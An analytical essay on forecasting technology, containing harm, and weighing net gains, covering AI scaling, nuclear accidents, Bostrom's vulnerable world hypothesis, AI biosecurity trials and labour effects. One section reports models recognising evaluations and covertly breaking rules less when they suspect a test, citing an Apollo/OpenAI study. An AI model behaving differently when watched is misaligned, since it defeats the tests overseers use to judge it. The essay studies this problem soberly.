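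Wrong forecasts are less of a problem if forecasters know how often they are likely to be wrong. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts judge the list. The panel gave high ratings to the forecasts of pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest ratings to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. It judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

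Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. The wording is ambiguous, but he has a good argument for his reading. The book also has a second list of "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. A government that relied on the list would have been misled more by the confidence of the forecasts than by their content.

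Forecasts on computers and communication stood out, and Albright found that about 80% of them were correct. Computing improved along an unusually steady trend for decades, which fits Mullins's finding that forecasting works best when it extends numerical trends. But being able to predict computing power doesn't mean being able to predict what people will do with it, and the same distinction has become important for AI.

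### What scale predicts about AI, and what it doesn't

Developers can predict one property of a language model, its "loss", very well before they train it. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how bad those guesses are on average. The loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so they can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a big one. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to its 2023 technical report.

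However, customers care about whether a model can fix a program or draft a contract, and such abilities can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the whole task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. A forecaster who is wrong by one percentage point about the steps can be wrong by about 25 points about the task. Mistakes are less likely to ruin real tasks, since a model can often notice and correct them, but then the forecaster also has to predict how well it does that.

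The loss is also an average over an enormous amount of text. A model could get much better at chemistry while its average loss hardly changed, because so little of the text is about chemistry. And developers keep improving a model after pretraining, for example by giving it tools or more computing time per answer, and the original curve doesn't cover these improvements.

Expert judgement has not filled this gap. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But in 2026 the institute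 concluded from more recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Kahn and Wiener had overestimated progress, so forecasters can't correct every technology forecast by assuming that progress will be slower than enthusiasts expect.

Even measuring what current models can do has become difficult. METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's pace, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This requires tasks that the model often fails. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a model completes every task, the results give only a lower bound on its ability, and any forecast that extends the trend from there is based on a guess.

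### When a model can recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a product will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption can be wrong even for a machine that nobody would say has intentions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't predict the cars' emissions on the road.

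A language model may recognise a test even if nobody programmed it to. Test scenarios often look slightly artificial, such as a tempting secret file in an otherwise empty folder, and models are trained on a lot of text about how people test AI. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 2% of their trials (0.2 × 10%). Now suppose that after further training they see 1%. They can't tell from this result whether the model has become half as likely to misbehave or behaves exactly as before in ordinary cases and now recognises 90% of tests.

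Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI ran into this problem in a September 2025 study. They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding information from users. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

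Such tests are still useful, because testers learn something important if a model misbehaves even when it suspects a test. A good result is harder to interpret. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations, and developers can compare the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use. That comparison is the most direct check on the forecast, but when a new model is released to the public, developers can make it only after customers have started to rely on the model.

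## Manageable risk: whether harm can be contained

People can use a technology safely without foreseeing all its effects if they can contain any harm it causes. A risk is manageable when the harm has a limit, people notice it in time, they can reverse it, and they can insure against it. A burst washing-machine hose meets all four requirements. It can ruin a kitchen but not a street, the owner sees the water, a carpenter can replace the floor, and an insurer will sell a policy.

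A risk can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The harm from asbestos was limited, but hardly anyone noticed it in time, because workers often fell ill decades after breathing in the fibres. By then, builders had put asbestos in millions of buildings.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, because it knows how often a roulette wheel lands on red. The first company to sell a new kind of machine faces uncertainty, because there are no past accidents to count.

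Insurers prefer risks with known probabilities, but known probabilities aren't enough. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1 in 500 chance per year of a fire that costs $200,000. An insurer can expect about 20 fires and $4 million in claims a year, so an annual premium of $400 per household covers the average loss. Now suppose all the houses stand below one dam, which has a 1 in 500 chance per year of bursting and destroying them all. The average loss is still $4 million a year, but if the dam bursts, the insurer owes $2 billion at once, equal to 500 years of premiums.

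Software can create losses of the second kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on the same day. With nuclear power, insurers had no record of accidents and couldn't afford the full cost of a major one, so they would cover only part of it. In 1957 the United States Congress therefore capped what reactor operators would have to pay. An insurer's refusal means that people with money at stake couldn't put an affordable limit on the loss, though it doesn't prove that the technology is too dangerous.

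A calculated figure can also make uncertainty look like risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, when in fact the other contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

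Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom thinks we may consider ourselves lucky that the mistake was in the other calculation. If an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, nobody should be billion-to-one confident that the disaster won't happen.

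### Errors that people survive

Most technologies became safe because people learned from accidents. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who studied accident statistics and responded with new rules, devices and designs.

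People can make a technology safer by learning from its accidents only if someone survives to study them. An airline crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators recover the flight recorder and other airlines change their procedures. If a technology's first accident destroyed civilisation, nobody could improve its design afterwards.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one (0.99⁸⁰). At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%, so eighty years without nuclear war can't settle which figure is closer to the truth. Experts disagree widely. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also scholars who think the probability was always very low.

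Near misses can partly make up for a lack of accidents to learn from, as long as people recognise them and pass on the lessons. Sociologists and political scientists have long disputed whether organisations can do this reliably.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. The parts of such systems interact in complex ways, so small failures combine into something neither the designers nor the operators expected. The systems are also tightly coupled: one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think.

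Perrow counts a system among the most dangerous only if it is both complex and tightly coupled, as a nuclear power station is. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the library stays open if a lecturer falls ill. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough that everyone can see where it has jammed.

Perrow thought no form of management could fully solve the problem. Operators need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex, but they need strict central procedures when coupling is tight, and an organisation can't easily provide both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

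Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. During flight operations on a carrier, authority shifts to whoever knows the job best, regardless of rank, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. These organisations seemed to combine improvisation with strict procedure, which Perrow thought very difficult.

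The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania fits parts of both accounts. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps were replacing it until the operators cut them back, because another instrument suggested the system had too much water. About half of the reactor core melted.

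Each of these failures was minor, and the operators' decisions made sense given what their instruments showed. The accident was Perrow's main example of a normal accident. But in September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut back the emergency water. Someone noticed in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning, but new instructions never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. An organisation like those the Berkeley group described would probably have passed the warning on.

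After the accident, American power companies founded an institute to share such lessons, and no commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since. This supports the Berkeley group. Perrow could reply that the next accident will come from a combination nobody has reported yet. His theory is hard to refute, because he gave no way of measuring complexity or coupling, and any period without an accident can be attributed to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow, partly because military organisations had often explained away their near misses.

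During the Three Mile Island accident, the containment building held, so people nearby received very little radiation, although the clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Even if Perrow is right that accidents in such systems are inevitable, engineers can often limit the harm.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom is concerned with technologies whose harm nobody can contain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

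Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

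He distinguishes four ways in which this could happen:

| Type | What makes the technology ruinous | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use their destructive power | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
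| 2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Emissions warm the planet by 15°C or more |
| 0 | Well-meaning people go ahead without knowing of a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

Bostrom develops the first example through the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. If bombs had turned out to be easy to make, Szilard could not have convinced his colleagues without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Other physicists would have discovered it anyway, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass.

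Some familiar remedies do little against a danger of this kind. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Improving people's motives helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by only about 6 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5). Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

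That leaves two drastic remedies. One is policing so effective that it stops practically every attempt at mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, while software checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The other remedy is a global authority strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. He thinks governments may have to build both in advance, since a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

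Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He also doesn't say whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers, which include helping a despotic government stay in power. His more immediate suggestions are much milder, such as background checks for people in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA.

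### Objections to the premises and the remedies

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that invention isn't a blind draw, because new technologies develop from existing ones through many steps. Researchers could therefore map the possibilities and mark the dangerous regions in advance. He compares this to how a good car mechanic roughly understands how the parts fit together without knowing each one in detail. But experts have a poor record of forecasting technology, and the map would need to be most accurate where researchers know least. The map could also help people develop the technologies it was meant to prevent. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suspects that early warnings about AI inspired several people to start what are now leading AI companies.

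The rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as weakly governed as it is now. Some people argue that if there were an easy way to destroy everything, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen answers with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants might think it impossible until they had learned a great deal of chemistry. After that, anyone could set the whole surface alight. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter come about by chance, but a scientist who understands the possibilities can look for the dangerous ones.

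Nielsen also came to think that how dangerous an invention is depends on the circumstances. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. Nielsen (2024) adds in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the order of inventions matters, since long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield against them already exists. The colour of a ball can therefore depend on when somebody draws it. This makes the urn a worse metaphor, but it also means people can do more about the risk than hope or rely on surveillance.

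Bostrom's premise about how many people want mass destruction is also doubtful. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to the undeterrable group, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Very few people have ever attempted mass destruction, and those who are angry enough often lack the patience or skill. However, Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom's argument concerns technologies that would require little skill.

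The remedies have drawn more criticism than the hypothesis. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a comment, the essay's author adds that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against an easily made weapon. It does seem unnecessary in some cases, since a vaccine or an air filter might be enough to stop a particular germ. But Bostrom's claim is about a general ability to stop such weapons, including those nobody has a defence against.

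Ćirković thinks oppression helps create people who want destruction. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but if Ćirković is right, a surveillance state meant to prevent destruction could make it more likely.

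Pinker rejects technological prophecy in general, arguing that prophets of doom ignore the norms and institutions that determine how people use technology. Governments jailed and guillotined writers when people still wrote with quills, while the most technologically advanced countries now tend to be the freest. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker adds that panic about suitcase bombs and home-made germs pushes governments into the surveillance that other prophets fear.

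He considers fears about AI equally confused. He argues that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not imply a desire to dominate. He also thinks it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it. He says engineers develop AI step by step and test it as they go, as they do with any other technology.

Institutions have made everyday technology much safer, and Pinker is right that doom-sayers often ignore them. But accident deaths fell because of feedback, which works only when people survive to learn from the harm. His confidence in testing is harder to share now that some models can detect when they are being tested. He wrote in 2019 that AI succeeded only where no stepwise or abstract reasoning was necessary, which has not been true for some years. His argument about motives doesn't depend on that claim,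 but it offers little reassurance about misuse, because a system without desires can still help a person who wants to kill.

### When many people can cause a disaster

A tiny chance of disaster per person can add up to a large one if enough people have the means. Let *p* be the chance that one actor causes irreversible harm in a year, and let *n* be the number of actors multiplied by the number of years. The chance that an actor does no harm in a given year is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody ever does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

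P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in a million. With 1,000 actors over a century, *n* is 100,000 and P is about 9.5%. With 100,000 actors, P reaches 9.5% in a single year. If they kept their abilities for a century, a disaster would be practically certain. Bostrom writes in a note that the probability approaches one as the number of independent actors grows.

The formula assumes that the actors are independent, so that one actor's restraint is no evidence of another's. Real actors share laws, suppliers, ideologies and technical obstacles. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the weapon doesn't work for anyone, and a 10% chance that it works and each actor has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of using it. The average *p* is still one in a million, but the chance of disaster with 100,000 actors in one year falls to about 6.3%. In the extreme case where either all of them cause the harm or none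 does, the chance is only one in a million. However the actors are connected, the chance can't exceed *n* × *p*, or 10%, so assuming independence gives nearly the worst result for a given average *p*.

This changes if civilisation can survive one attack but not a hundred. Independent attackers who average one attack a year between them would almost never produce a hundred in the same year, but attackers who copied one another might. A published recipe could also raise *p* for everyone at once, in which case the original average was too low.

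Lowering either *p* or *n* reduces P. If 1,000 people instead of 100,000 have access for a year, the risk falls from 9.5% to 0.1%. This is the reasoning behind limiting who may buy dangerous materials, and AI developers now apply it to their models.

### Danger thresholds for AI

Some AI developers define dangerous levels of ability in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them, so that they can act before an accident reveals the danger. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Broadly, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems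 and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, after pausing some training to strengthen them. It planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, and then to expand access for people who defend computer systems. For everyone else, Astra should refuse dangerous requests. In tests designed to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

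That is a large improvement, but the formula for many actors also applies to many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true figure could be much lower, because a trick that fails once may keep failing, and OpenAI has other systems that look for misuse and can block it. Neither these systems nor the limits on access would protect anyone if thieves copied the model itself.

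Damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Companies can restore data from backups and repair the flaw, and a model that finds flaws can help defenders find them before attackers do. The damage may still be hard to contain because millions of computers run the same software, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Harm from a contagious disease is harder to reverse and to contain, because deaths are permanent and nobody can patch a pathogen the way they patch software.

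Anthropic therefore has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic sets these thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

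### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Well-resourced attackers are few, so the many-actors calculation depends heavily on whether AI also helps novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

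Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

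The result is reassuring, but AI may still make a difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Their estimate for completing the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

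Even a modest effect can matter when there are many actors. If AI multiplied the one-in-a-million chance in the earlier example by 1.32, the yearly risk from 100,000 actors would rise from 9.5% to 12.4%, or to about 21% at the top of the range. This is only an illustration, because finishing some laboratory tasks is far from causing a disaster. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

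Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them keep improving. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a less reassuring study of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The two findings are compatible if AI is better at explaining a procedure than at teaching the manual skill to carry it out, but that gap may narrow as laboratories automate more of their work.

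Later evidence on novices is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, although it admits that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was an extreme outlier. A trial that small can easily miss a real effect. The comparison also mainly shows whether Beam adds to an existing danger, not how large that danger is. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

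## Net gain: whether the benefits exceed the harms

A technology yields a net gain if its benefits exceed its harms. To judge this, people have to decide whose benefits and harms count, what alternative to compare the technology with, how far ahead to look and what unit to measure them in. Two people who agree on every fact about a technology can still disagree about its net gain if they make these choices differently.

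Suppose a pesticide saves crops worth $1 million and does $400,000 of damage to a river. It brings a net gain of $600,000 compared with using no pesticide. But if a milder pesticide would save $900,000 of crops and do $50,000 of damage, its net gain would be $850,000, which is $250,000 more than the stronger one brings.

The length of time matters because harms often arrive later than benefits. An honest assessment of asbestos in 1950 would probably have found a net gain. In The Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, the physicist and theologian Ian Barbour objects that economic decisions almost ignore distant consequences, because people discount them at the current interest rate. At 5% a year, $1 million of harm a century from now counts as about $7,600 today. The usual defence of discounting is that someone could invest the $7,600 now and have $1 million ready for the victims, but this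 helps the victims only if someone actually makes the investment.

### Ninety winners and ten losers

Suppose a technology makes ninety people better off by 10 units each and ten people worse off by 50 units each. The gains total 900 units and the losses 500, so the net gain is 400 units.

Economists have two well-known tests for such a change. Under the Pareto test, a change is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses, so this one fails. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after two economists who proposed versions of it in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This one passes, because if each winner paid 6, each loser would receive 54, and all hundred people would end up 4 better off.

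But the Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. If they don't, ten people lose 50 each so that others can gain 10 each, and the total is still +400. The Pareto test protects the ten, but it is too strict for most purposes, since a single candle maker could have used it to block electric light.

If the units are dollars, the total also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose the ten losers are so poor that a dollar matters twice as much to them. Their losses then count as 1,000 against gains of 900, and the net gain becomes a net loss. For some harms, such as death, no payment could compensate the victim.

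### A small chance of a very large loss

An unlikely outcome can also change the sign of the total. For example, a technology with a 99% chance of a gain of 100 and a 1% chance of a loss of 20,000 loses 101 on average (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101).

If the chance of the disaster were 0.4% instead of 1%, the average would be a gain of about 20. Experience is a poor way to tell these two cases apart, just as we can't determine how likely a nuclear war is from eighty years without one.

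The size of the loss matters as much as its probability and is often as uncertain. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 20,000, the average is a gain of 49 even at a 1% chance. Anyone free to assign any size to an imagined disaster can therefore condemn any technology. A reasonable safeguard is to require some evidence that a disaster could happen before counting it. Requiring that it has already happened would be unreasonable, because the disasters that matter most here are the ones people can't recover from.

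### Floridi's double charge

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that people mistake a balance of good and evil for neutrality. In OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), an essay for a conference on learning technology, he compares two balls that are both at rest. No force acts on the first. Two equal forces push the second in opposite directions, and it will start to roll as soon as one of them grows stronger. (The physics is a little loose, since a ball lying on a table also has two balanced forces acting on it, its weight and the push of the table.)

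Floridi thinks every technology is like the second ball. People design it for some users and uses and not for others, so moral forces are always acting on it. He calls it "double-charged", meaning that it has tendencies towards both good and evil, usually of unequal strength. A coffee maker can burn someone's fingers, but its tendency towards good is far stronger. A kitchen knife's two tendencies are closer to equal. A child's butter knife leans towards good and a bayonet towards evil, although someone could spread butter with the bayonet if necessary.

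Being double-charged differs from having a dual use. Whether nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses is a factual question. A supporter and an opponent of nuclear weapons can agree that it does but disagree about whether it leans towards good in either use.

Floridi then claims that digital technologies, including AI, lean strongly towards the good "when properly designed". He compares them to a Swiss Army knife and treats harmful ones as exceptions for designers to fix. The claim is hard to test because it depends on what "properly designed" means. If it means that a product does what its makers intended, then well-made spyware is properly designed, yet it leans towards evil. If it means designed to do more good than harm, the claim is nearly empty, because it would be true of any technology. Floridi also doesn't count digital technologies or their effects. He is more convincing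 about responsibility, because designers can often change the balance, as they did with microwave ovens that stop when someone opens the door.

A net gain neither supports nor refutes neutrality, although people sometimes defend a technology as neutral because it does more good than harm. Suppose a thousand people use a tool that helps each of them equally with whatever they want to do. If 990 of them each want to do 1 unit of good and ten each want to do 1 unit of harm, the net gain is 980, and all of it comes from the users. Finding out whether the technology itself favors good or harm requires keeping the users the same and changing the technology. Floridi's knives show such a difference, because the same thousand people would do more harm with bayonets than with butter knives. Like the bench with bars, the knives are a counterexample to the claim that effects depend only on users, whether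 the total is a net gain or a net harm.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Economists have run this kind of comparison on social media by paying randomly chosen users to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then randomly divided the 61% who wanted less than $102 into a group they paid to deactivate and a group that stayed on Facebook.

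Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. They worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and text. They offered 27% of the participants $150 to stay off for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks off.

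| Experiment | Participants | Time off the platform | Improvement in well-being or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,670 | Four weeks, compared with none | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.041 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22% as large as that from a typical treatment, and the improvement from leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after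 the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 improved more when they left Instagram, by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

People who left were slightly happier, which suggests that the platforms do slightly more harm than good, but the value users put on Facebook in dollars suggests the opposite. Participants in the 2018 study wanted an average of $180 to give it up for four weeks, after adjustments to make the sample resemble American users in general. That comes to $31 billion across 172 million users. After four weeks without Facebook, people asked up to 14% less to give it up for another four, so some of that value may have been habit or a mistake about what they would miss, but most of it remained. The study also found that people who left became less polarised about policy and knew less about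 the news. It leaves open whether happiness or money is the better measure.

People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube and provides little evidence about life offline. Each participant also left while their friends stayed, so the results don't show what would happen if everyone left together. Fewer than 1% of the people invited in 2020 completed the study. Those who did were willing to leave for $25 a week, and people who depend more on the platforms may react differently.

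These results fit Floridi's general thesis better than his claim about digital technology. Two of the world's largest digital products appear to have both good and bad effects, and measured by happiness, the good effects are not much stronger than the bad. The harm to the average user is also too small to justify comparing Facebook to a bayonet.

### What AI has added so far

The measured benefit of AI depends on how close to the customer one measures it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. By the time developers were using the most autonomous tools, they saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

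Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. Suppose a program takes five days to write and five to review. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 6.8 days instead of ten, so output rises by 47%. Even if the writing took no time, output could only double. AI could remove more of the delay by writing code that needs less review.

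The study also covered four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers need longer to find the good ones. The study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

AI's productivity gains may be starting to show in national statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no sign of them in aggregate data, but changed that assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures.

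### Whether young workers are paying for it

The clearest candidates for the ten losers are people looking for their first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

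Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused this. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work is a better explanation, because it makes beginners harder to supervise and train. The two causes are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries up to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

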